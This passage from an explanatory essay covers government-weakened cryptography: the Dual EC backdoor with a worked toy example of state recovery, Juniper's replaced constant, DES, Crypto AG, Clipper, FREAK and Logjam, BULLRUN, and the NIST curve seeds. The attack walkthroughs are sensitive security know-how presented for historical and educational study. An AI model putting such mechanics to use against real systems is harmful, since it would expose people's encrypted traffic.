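3. **Does review restrain the agencies?** Daniel and Joyce both relied on officials from across the government to weigh the public's interest. Critics doubt that officials meeting in secret will overrule the spies.
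4. **Can outsiders tell good advice from bad?** An agency's expertise helps a hospital only if the people who build its router can safely act on what the agency recommends.
5. **Does separation help?** Levy expected separate defenders to see fewer flaws. Schneier expected them to be freer to fix the ones they saw.
6. **Does any of this carry over to AI?** People who break into computers for a living are well placed to judge whether an AI model can do the same. Their experience may be less useful for judging whether it will deceive its developers.

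## Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a hidden key

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is the best-documented case of critics accusing the NSA of planting a weakness in a public standard. NIST recommended the generator from 2006 to 2013. The NSA designed it and chose two constants inside it, and whoever chooses those constants can keep a secret number that lets them predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody has published that number or proved that the NSA has it, but cryptographers such as Bernstein and Green are nearly sure that it does.

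### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A computer can't calculate a truly random number, because anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. A router collects a little randomness from unpredictable physical events in its hardware, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the router needs. The generator keeps an internal number called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so it must be practically impossible to work out the state from an output.

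Outsiders see some of these outputs. When two computers open a connection under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web traffic, each sends the other a random number that any eavesdropper can read. This number only has to be different every time. The same generator then produces a secret number, from which the computers derive their encryption key. An eavesdropper who can work out the generator's state from the public number can also calculate the secret number and read the traffic.

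### The algorithm

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, which here means the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as

y² = x³ + 2x + 2 (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points on the curve into a third, so 3Q means Q + Q + Q. Doubling the point Q = (5, 1), for example, uses the slope (3x² + 2) ÷ 2y = 77 ÷ 2, which is 13 modulo 17 because 2 × 13 and 77 both leave a remainder of 9. The new x is 13² − 2 × 5 = 159, which leaves a remainder of 6. The new y is 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14, which is the same as 3 modulo 17. So 2Q = (6, 3).

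A computer can calculate sQ quickly even when s has more than 70 digits. On a large curve, nobody knows a practical way to recover s from Q and sQ, and much of today's encryption depends on that.

Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q. From a state s it calculates:

- **the output**, which is the x-coordinate of sQ with the first 16 bits cut off
- **the next state**, which is the x-coordinate of sP

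On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, a coordinate has 256 bits, so each step yields 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Neither calculation is easy to reverse, so the design looks safe. But suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. That person can take an output, restore the point sQ and multiply it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, and every later output follows from it.

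To restore the point, the attacker tries all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. About half give an x-coordinate that belongs to no point on the curve. For each of the rest, the curve's equation gives two values of y, but both lead to the same next state. The attacker then computes the output that each remaining candidate would produce and keeps the one that correctly predicts the next few bytes.

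The small curve above shows the whole attack, without the cutting of bits. These are the first ten multiples of Q:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q | 10Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) | (7, 11) |

Let e be 5, so that P = 5Q = (9, 16), and let the generator be in state 2. Its output is the x-coordinate of 2Q, which is 6. An eavesdropper who sees the 6 puts it into the equation and finds y² = 230, which is 9 modulo 17, so y can be 3. She multiplies (6, 3) by 5 and gets 10Q, or (7, 11). Its x-coordinate, 7, is the generator's next state, so she knows before the generator produces its next output that it will be the x-coordinate of 7Q, which is 0.

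### Who could know the secret number

For any two such points P and Q on P-256, there is a number e for which P = eQ, so the hidden key always exists. On the small curve, anyone can find e by trying multiples of Q until one equals P. P-256 has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, too many for that search to be feasible.

But the person who chose the points can find e easily. A designer could start with P = (9, 16), pick the secret number 4, and publish 4P, which is (5, 1), as Q. On this curve, 19 copies of any point add up to zero, so 5Q = 20P = P. The designer, who knows the secret number, can therefore work out that e is 5.

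A designer who wanted to reassure users could instead run a public phrase through a scrambling function and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q, so that nobody would know e.

A secret e comes close to the NOBUS ideal because a rival can't find it by looking for programming mistakes. The rival has to steal the number or break elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

### How the constants got into three standards

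The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, began work on random number generators around 1998. According to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, the work went slowly and eventually became mainly a project of NIST and the NSA, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. The public couldn't read ANSI's documents, so academics had little chance to comment. NIST's version lists Kelsey and a colleague as authors, but *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes him as saying that P and Q came from Dual EC's designers at the NSA.

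The design also reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved ISO's own draft, which did not include Dual EC. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC two years later. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) covers this history in detail.

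They also reproduce an email exchange from October 2004, which became public ten years later. Kelsey had asked Don Johnson, who presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. The designer in the example above knew e because Q was made this way. Johnson wrote that there was another way to generate Q, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not free to discuss it publicly. The other way would have made it much harder for anyone to know e. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

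Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, who took part in the ANSI discussions for the Canadian company Certicom, understood that the generator could have a backdoor. In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application that explained how the holder of the secret number could predict the generator's output, how police might use this for wiretaps, and how to prevent it. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense for a secrecy review that spring, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the attack by April at the latest. The department recommended against secrecy, and the application went online in July 2006. Certicom would have learned from a secrecy order that it had found something important, which may explain the recommendation if the NSA had a backdoor to protect. Hardly anyone noticed the application until December 2013.

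Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, also reported the attack to the ANSI group in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for federal certification, and thought it reasonable to let others generate their own points.

NIST could have recommended a new Q and kept the NSA's as an option. Instead it added instructions for generating other points, advised readers not to follow them, and required the NSA's points in any product that needed certification. In *The basic back door* (2014), Kelsey is on record as saying that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used other points. (Juniper Networks had, though this didn't protect its customers.)

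In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the draft generator also had a basic defect, a measurable bias in its output. Two Dutch researchers improved his attack in May and called the generator insecure. The obvious repair was to cut many more bits from each output. This would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker missing 128 bits would have 2¹²⁸ candidates to try instead of 65,536. NIST published the standard that June without the repair.

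A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more reliable. NIST allowed products to mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version this often prevented the attack, because the generator changed s before multiplying it by P and so never calculated the sP that e reveals. The revised generator calculated sP at the end of every request, before any new data went in. An attacker could then recover the state and only had to guess the extra data. NIST said the change was meant to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues answer that a simpler change would have done this better without helping an attacker. Their criticism seems right, but it doesn't prove that NIST's reason was dishonest.

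In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the possible backdoor at a large cryptography conference. Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would have them, and kept Dual EC in the standard. Kelsey (2015) acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the generator.

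### RSA and the ten million dollars

Few companies had an obvious reason to choose Dual EC. Green estimates on Cryptography Engineering that it was at least a hundred times slower than the three other generators in the NIST standard. But RSA Security, one of the best-known security companies, made it the default generator in BSAFE, a library of encryption code that other companies built into their products. After 2007, most cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody used Dual EC.

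Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Two people familiar with the contract told Menn about the payment. Most of the dozen current and former RSA employees he interviewed thought the company had made a mistake, and several said government officials had misled it by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

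Two days later RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgment when doubts arose in 2007. It also said it had never signed a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

RSA's statement doesn't deny the payment, and all of it could be true if RSA took the money without knowing about the backdoor, as several of Menn's interviewees described. RSA confirmed the default setting, but the evidence for the $10 million is two anonymous sources and RSA's failure to deny it.

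RSA adopted Dual EC two years before NIST approved it, which also complicates Green's argument that NIST's approval made the generator hard for companies to refuse. At most, the approval explains why RSA kept Dual EC after 2007.

### The leaks and the withdrawal

On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a "fatal weakness" in a standard NIST adopted in 2006. It added that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007, a description that fits Dual EC. In the memos, the agency reportedly called the effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". Other leaked papers described the wider BULLRUN program.

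NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC within days. NIST (2014) removed it from a draft revision on April 21, 2014, and published the final version without it in June 2015. NIST cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and did not say it had found a backdoor. NIST acknowledges on its history page that cryptographers had identified the potential weakness while the standard was still in development.

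CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, compiled responses from companies in *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013). It listed only RSA as having Dual EC switched on by default. Microsoft, BlackBerry, McAfee and several others had included it as an option. This suggests that most products were never exposed, although other companies' products also contained RSA's BSAFE. CERT/CC knew of no attacks that had used the weakness.

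### How practical the attack was

A backdoor that works in theory may be useless on a real network, because TLS reveals little of the generator's output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested whether the backdoor could be exploited in RSA's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and the widely used free library OpenSSL. They didn't know the NSA's e, so they replaced the points in each library with a pair whose e they knew. Then they watched connections being set up, as an eavesdropper would, and tried to recover the generator's state with a cluster of 16 processors.

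| Library and situation | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|
| BSAFE for the C language | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection recorded | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, one connection only | about 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, repaired, all extra data known | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL, repaired, exact microsecond unknown | 83 minutes |

The times differ because the libraries revealed different amounts of Dual EC output. The public random number in TLS contains 28 random bytes, and a full Dual EC output has 30. In BSAFE for Java, the attacker had to guess the two missing bytes as well as the two that Dual EC always cuts off, about four billion combinations. BSAFE for C sent another random value, the session ID, just before the public number. Together they revealed a complete output, so the attacker had to guess only the two bytes that Dual EC cuts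 off, which have 65,536 combinations.

OpenSSL was harder to attack because it mixed the time, a counter and a process number into each request, and the attacker had to guess any of these she didn't know. It also had a bug that stopped Dual EC from working, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL. The researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack OpenSSL's version.

About 1,000 processors, which an intelligence agency could easily afford, would have brought most of these times below a minute. The attack also works on traffic recorded years earlier. Once an attacker has a server's state, she can read later connections that other people make to that server.

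The tests show that the backdoor was practical for anyone who had the key, but they can't show who had it. In May 2014, a month after Checkoway and colleagues posted their paper, Richard George, former technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, said that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and carry out the attack in real life, and that nobody had done it.

### What Extended Random would have added

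Extended Random, the 2008 proposal to add more random data to TLS, would have supplied the two missing bytes and cut the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000. The saving hardly matters for a single target, but it would matter a great deal to an agency that wanted to read millions of connections. On the two larger curves in the standard, each output has 46 or 63 bytes, so the attack is infeasible with only 28 bytes unless some such extension supplies more.

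The proposal's stated reason was that the Department of Defense wanted public random numbers at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues object that the document never defines this phrase, which cryptographers don't commonly use, and that no known attack comes close to exploiting the existing length. The proposal was one of four between 2006 and 2010 that would have made TLS reveal more random data, none of which became a standard.

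RSA put Extended Random into BSAFE anyway. Green and his colleagues found the code in 2014, but it was switched off in the free version they downloaded, so RSA might have written it only for government customers, whom the NSA would have little reason to spy on. Then in 2017 an engineer reported that some Canon printers couldn't connect under a new version of TLS. The printers used BSAFE with Extended Random switched on, which relied on an identification number that the new version needed for something else. RSA had therefore shipped the feature in ordinary consumer products. Green doesn't think anybody was spying on printers. He suspects that the devices the NSA cared about have since gone out of use, while old printer software survives.

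### Did the NSA keep the key?

George gave an innocent account in the same 2014 talk. He said that the NSA wanted to use Dual EC itself, and that he had told the standards group nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. By his account, other people could use any parameters they liked as long as the standard kept the NSA's.

George's account fits the NSA's request on behalf of existing devices, but not NIST's certification rule, which kept other users from using their own points. If Menn's report is right, the account also doesn't explain the RSA contract, because an agency that expected nobody else to use the generator had no need to pay to make it a default. It also gives no reason for the NSA to oppose a method that would have made its Q trustworthy.

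The NSA's own use of Dual EC is also weak evidence that the agency planted no back door. A weakness that only the holder of e can use, unlike an ordinary flaw in AES, would leave American secrets safe from everyone except the NSA.

In February 2015 the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published an article by Michael Wertheimer, whom it presented as the NSA's director of research. He wrote that the agency should have dropped Dual EC as soon as researchers discovered the potential backdoor, called its failure to do so "regrettable", and admitted that this cast suspicion on its other standards work. Green answered that Wertheimer regretted only the continued support after 2007 and still defended the original decision. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* asks why Wertheimer couldn't simply say whether P and Q contained a backdoor. It also reports the NSA's statement that he had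 retired in the fall of 2014 and submitted the article afterwards, so his regret is not quite an apology from the agency.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the accusation than for others. Documents and NIST's own staff establish that the NSA supplied the constants. Johnson's email is good evidence that the agency blocked a safer way to generate them. There is a strong inference that the NSA kept e, because the leaked memos, as reporters described them, say that it built the weakness deliberately, and a deliberate backdoor is useless without its key. There is still only suspicion that the NSA ever used e to read anyone's traffic.

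### The firewall whose lock somebody changed

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which were similar to the hospital's router, to banks, telephone companies and the US military. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs). On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' software, and that the code could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic.

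*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) compared dozens of versions of ScreenOS to work out what had happened. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with two apparent safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through an older, sound generator before anyone saw it. But a programming mistake disabled the second safeguard. The two generators shared a counter, and Dual EC left it at the value that marked the older generator's work as finished, so the older generator never ran and Dual EC's raw output went straight onto the network.

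Two other changes in the same release helped attackers. Juniper lengthened the public random numbers in its VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least about 26. It also began producing those numbers in advance, so the generator usually produced a connection's public number before its secret one. An attacker could then often break a connection without having seen any other traffic.

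To check this, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew the secret number, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic, though in one common configuration a strong password shared by both ends would have stopped them. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made all the 2008 changes. They couldn't tell from the software whether this was carelessness or design.

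In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the secret number for the old Q lost access, and whoever made the new Q presumably gained it. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to such accusations being made "in the absence of conclusive evidence".

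A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that Juniper had used Dual EC because the Pentagon made it a condition of some future contracts, although some of the company's engineers were worried about it. Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer" but wouldn't name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. The claim that the customer was the Pentagon rests on Bloomberg's four anonymous sources.

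The evidence does not establish that China took over an NSA backdoor, though people often describe the affair that way. The NSA's e would not have worked with Juniper's original Q, so the NSA could have read the traffic only if it had supplied that Q or otherwise learned its secret number. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q. Perhaps nobody could use the backdoor until the intruders changed Q.

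Even so, the case exposes a gap in Hayden's NOBUS test. He asked whether anyone else could exploit a weakness. Nobody could have calculated the secret number for Juniper's Q, but the intruders didn't need it because they could replace that Q with their own.

Juniper's general counsel told Congress in 2020 that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Green agreed that the hackers hadn't used it to get in, but said they had apparently used their access to turn it into a tool for spying. Hackers who can edit a company's software can plant other weaknesses too, and these intruders, or others, added a secret master password. But logging in with the password left a small trace on the device, while spying with the new Q left none, and the generator's output looked as random as before. So Dual EC probably made the spying much harder to notice.

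Juniper's first repair restored its old Q. The company didn't remove Dual EC from ScreenOS until 2016, after researchers had publicized the remaining danger. When Bloomberg published its investigation in 2021, no victim other than Juniper was publicly known, though the company had warned that customers couldn't tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about Dual EC, but later said it couldn't find the report.

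## Other cases of weakened encryption, proven and suspected

The NSA apparently weakened Dual EC, a public standard, and concealed what it had done. Few other known cases involve both a public standard and a concealed weakness. The US government argued openly for the Clipper chip and for limits on exported encryption, and the length of a DES key was public. Crypto AG's machines were secretly rigged, but they were one company's products, not a standard. Leaked NSA documents suggest that there were more cases like Dual EC but identify almost none of them.

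### The 56-bit key in DES

IBM wanted a 64-bit key for DES, but the final standard used 56 bits. According to Thomas Johnson's declassified internal history of the NSA, the agency had asked for 48. In 1977 the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and estimated that it would cost about $20 million. It would have tried every 56-bit key in 20 hours, and every 48-bit key in less than five minutes.

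Johnson also writes that the agency faced the question of whether a public standard could resist everything short of a massive search and still be broken by very expensive methods. This strengthens the inference that the NSA wanted the short key for spying, although Johnson presents it as a question, not a decision. A 1978 Senate committee investigation gave a milder account, in which the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

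The people at risk were the banks and businesses that relied on DES into the 1990s. Nobody has publicly documented a theft by someone who searched through DES keys, though a foreign intelligence service would hardly have announced one. Customers could at least see how long the key was, and many banks later protected themselves by encrypting everything three times with different keys. (The NSA also changed the cipher's S-boxes, its scrambling tables, but that made DES stronger.)

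### Crypto AG

For more than half a century, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that they trusted to keep their messages secret. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Together with the NSA, they controlled hiring, designed the technology, sabotaged the algorithms and chose which countries to sell to, according to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020). The company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines.

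The evidence is better than for any other secret case. Miller worked from a 96-page CIA history completed in 2004 and a German oral history, and American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) also found no reason to doubt the CIA history, although it identified some false details about Switzerland.

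The victims were mainly the customers, some of them American allies. West German officials were often aghast at how eagerly the Americans spied on friends. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know his machines were rigged. Peter Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive in Washington, points to a different kind of harm, since American officials could read about human rights abuses as they happened and may have had a duty to expose or stop them.

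Crypto AG did little damage to security inside the United States because it sold its rigged machines to foreign governments, at a time when those governments and Americans used different equipment. The operation also missed the most important targets, because the Soviet Union and China suspected the company and never bought from it.

Even here, the weakness did not stay exclusive to the company's owners. GPDel found that Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 who owned the company and that it was exporting devices with breakable encryption. Swiss intelligence then began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could break the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The committee thinks that the Swiss government's own machines were sound, partly because Swiss officials could inspect them and influence their design, which most customers could not do.

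### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with a warrant. It used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which allows about 16 million times as many keys as DES. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury, would each hold half of it. On paper, this split was meant to prevent any one agency from having the whole key, but Ball, Borger and colleagues write in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that the plan would have ensured that the NSA always had it.

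At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained:

- the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, a short number calculated from other data to detect tampering (16 bits)

The chip at the other end decrypted the call only if the checksum was right. The police could use the serial number to request the two halves of the permanent key, then use those to recover the key for the call.

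Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so a block of random bits will pass about once in that many tries. Blaze fed random blocks to a test device until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. Two people using such a block would get the full protection of Skipjack, while the police would recover nonsense instead of a key. The delay made the method awkward for phone calls, but it would have worked well for email.

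Blaze's attack hurt the police rather than the chip's users, but it showed that the NSA could make a mistake in the part of the design that was meant to guarantee the government's access. The chip's secret cipher, Skipjack, held up better. When the NSA published it in 1998, cryptographers found no backdoor, and their best early attack broke 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling.

Clipper did little harm because it failed. Senators John Ashcroft and John Kerry, the televangelist Pat Robertson, Silicon Valley executives and the American Civil Liberties Union all opposed it, and the White House had backed down by 1996.

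### Export ciphers, FREAK and Logjam

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon. Companies selling software abroad usually had to limit cipher keys to 40 bits and keys for RSA, a method of exchanging secrets, to 512 bits. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can decrypt the messages. The government set these limits so that it could read foreign traffic, and this purpose was publicly known.

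The exported products were weak from the start. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the 40-bit encryption on a web connection in eight days with borrowed computers. The machine that later broke a DES message in 56 hours could have made a comparable search through 40-bit keys in about three seconds.

American websites had to communicate with foreign browsers, so their servers supported both strong and export-grade encryption. The US government lifted most of the export limits in 2000, but many servers kept supporting export-grade encryption. In 2015, two groups of researchers found ways to force modern browsers to use it, a technique called a downgrade attack.

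Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues described the first, FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). Suppose that a patient opens a hospital's website over a café's Wi-Fi and that an attacker controls the network:

1. The patient's browser asks the hospital's server for strong encryption.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. The server obligingly sends a 512-bit key, signed to prove that it comes from the hospital.
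4. The browser should refuse a key that it never asked for, but bugs in software from Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made it accept.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, recovers the secret that the browser sends, and reads or alters everything that follows.

Factoring an export-grade RSA key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until their next restart, so an attacker who factored it once could break many connections. When the researchers announced the FREAK attack in March 2015, about 26 percent of all servers for encrypted websites accepted export-grade RSA. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the share was about 37 percent. The NSA's public website was vulnerable, and the researchers used it for their demonstration.

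Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described two months later in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, applied the same trick to Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The fault was in TLS itself, so the attack didn't need a browser bug. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the option it was using, so the browser took a 512-bit export prime for an ordinary one that happened to be small. About 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of preparatory calculation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

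Nobody has shown that criminals used either attack before the patches came out. But the export rules, which were meant to weaken only foreigners' security, exposed Americans long after the government had given up the policy. The rules and their purpose are fully documented. The later danger was an accident that nobody seems to have foreseen in the 1990s.

### BULLRUN and its budget

Paul Kocher, who helped design the protocol that became TLS, told Ball and colleagues that after losing the fight over Clipper, the NSA "went and did it anyway, without telling anyone." According to documents Snowden leaked, the agency spent billions of dollars from 2000 onward on ways to read encrypted traffic.

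The NSA's *Project BULLRUN* (2010), an internal guide to what staff had to keep secret, describes this program as broader than sabotage, though people often use the name BULLRUN as a synonym for sabotage. The guide lists hacking, interdiction (intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer), relationships with companies, help from other agencies and advanced mathematics. Much of what it describes is ordinary codebreaking. It records "some capabilities" against TLS, virtual private networks, internet phone calls and webmail, but warns that a capability does not necessarily mean decryption.

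The clearest evidence of sabotage is a leaked NSA budget cited by Bernstein, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), for a project of the same name. It never mentions BULLRUN, though the two efforts plainly overlapped. The project cost $298.6 million in 2011 and had $275.4 million for 2012, and the NSA requested $254.9 million for 2013. The listed uses for the money include inserting vulnerabilities and influencing standards for public-key technology. One goal for 2013 was to shape the world cryptography market so that the products sold there were easier for the NSA to break. But the project also paid for access to telephone networks and for some network defense work, so these totals overstate what the agency spent on weakening encryption.

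The documents are much better evidence of the policy than of any particular backdoor. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) reported that nothing in Snowden's archive identifies all or even most of the standards that the NSA had targeted. It restored a passage that the *New York Times* had blacked out, but the passage referred only to "the two leading encryption chips" and named no maker. Ball and colleagues wrote that the NSA had got into some chips either by persuading makers to add backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws, so even these chips may not have contained a planted weakness. Green told The Intercept that he suspected only a minority of products, but that foreign buyers had already become wary of all American encryption.

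By 2006 the NSA had broken the virtual private networks of three foreign airlines, a travel reservation system, one government's nuclear department and another's internet service. By 2010 Britain was reading 30 such networks under a parallel program and aimed to add 300. None of this proves that a planted weakness was involved.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the agencies would not be doing their job if they didn't try to counter their adversaries' use of encryption. That is a good defense of codebreaking, but it doesn't address the decision to weaken products that Americans also buy.

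### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied unexplained constants for a far more important standard than Dual EC. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256 and P-384, which now help secure much of the web. Each has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (modulo p),

where p is a large prime. To get b, the designer took a 160-bit number called a seed and put it through a hash, a scrambling function whose output nobody can steer. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that b came from the seed. But as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the NSA provided the seeds "with no explanation or justification."

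This left room for the NSA to choose a weak curve deliberately. A few curves are weak. For example, Bernstein and Tanja Lange explain in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* that if the number of points on a curve equals p, the calculation that ought to be infeasible becomes very easy. Anyone can check that NIST's curves don't have that defect. But if the NSA knew of another defect that affected one curve in a trillion, it could have tried about a trillion seeds, kept one that gave a weak curve, and published that seed, which would have looked as random as any other.

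Nobody ever found such a defect, and the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that it was implausible that the NSA had known of one for so long. They also recalled a scare from the early 1990s, when supporters of RSA claimed that the NSA had put a backdoor in a rival signature method that threatened RSA's business. But suspicion of the curves grew after the Snowden leaks, because Dual EC had made deliberate weakening look like something the NSA would do.

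No one could determine from the records how the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were chosen. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for them, told Bernstein in 2014 that he had hashed a joke sentence but couldn't remember it. Others recalled something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." The engineer Steve Weis sent NIST a records request titled *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, and the agency answered in 2019 that it had no relevant documents. Solinas died in 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, and people kept guessing sentences.

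In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an internal version of its AI model Claude had solved the mystery of the NIST P-256 seed. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, explains that Claude guessed that the NSA had used a standard random number generator from the 1990s, found traces of one in the seeds, and ran it backward to its starting value. That value was the time on the computer's clock, so the seeds had not been made from a sentence.

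Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. If the generator starts at 01:52:34 Universal Time on August 16, 1997, and its output is divided into 20-byte blocks, the 1,842nd block is the seed of P-256. The match can't be a coincidence, because two years of clock readings, with several thousand blocks from each, give fewer than a trillion possible seeds, out of about 10⁴⁸ numbers of that length.

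A seed only needs to be something the designer didn't select for a hidden purpose. It doesn't need to be secret, so a clock-started generator can be acceptable here even though it would be a terrible source of secret keys, which an attacker could find by trying every second of the year. The NSA also had few seeds to select from. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could pick any of them, and then any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, which gives about a billion choices, or about 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed scheme anyone had proposed for rigging the curves, by Bernstein and Lange, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many choices.

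A billion choices would still be enough to find a defect that affected one curve in a million, but a defect that common would have had to escape more than 25 years of public research. A saboteur would also have had no reason to search only among clock readings, because the NSA never told anyone about the clock and any 160-bit number would have served.

About half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. Valsorda suspects a bug or some quirk of the procedure. For P-256, the program had found a usable seed at the 876th block, before it reached the published one, but for P-384 and P-521 the published seed was the first usable one.

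The NSA could have prevented the suspicion about the NIST curves in 2000 by publishing a few lines of code. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says the suspicion held back adoption of the curves, and Valsorda thinks it damaged confidence in sound cryptography. A German group that published its own curves in 2005 derived their seeds from the digits of π and e, which leaves a designer much less room to cheat.

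The suspicion of NIST's curves was reasonable, though wrong. For years outsiders had two sets of constants from the same agency, which had explained neither. They had better grounds for distrusting Dual EC, because researchers had shown how its backdoor would work, while nobody could point to a weakness in the curves. Valsorda now recommends NIST's curves over Bernstein's competing design, though post-quantum cryptography is about to replace both.

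## Whether a secret flaw stays secret

An agency that keeps a flaw under Hayden's test is betting that nobody else will be able to use it. With an ordinary software flaw, it can lose that bet in two ways. Somebody can steal the exploit, or somebody can find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. (Juniper's intruders did neither, because they could simply replace the company's constant with their own.)

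The NSA's loss of ETERNALBLUE, its exploit for Windows, shows how much damage a theft can do. Rediscovery is harder to observe. The best evidence on it comes from two 2017 studies, which disagree and predate the AI models that now find flaws in bulk.

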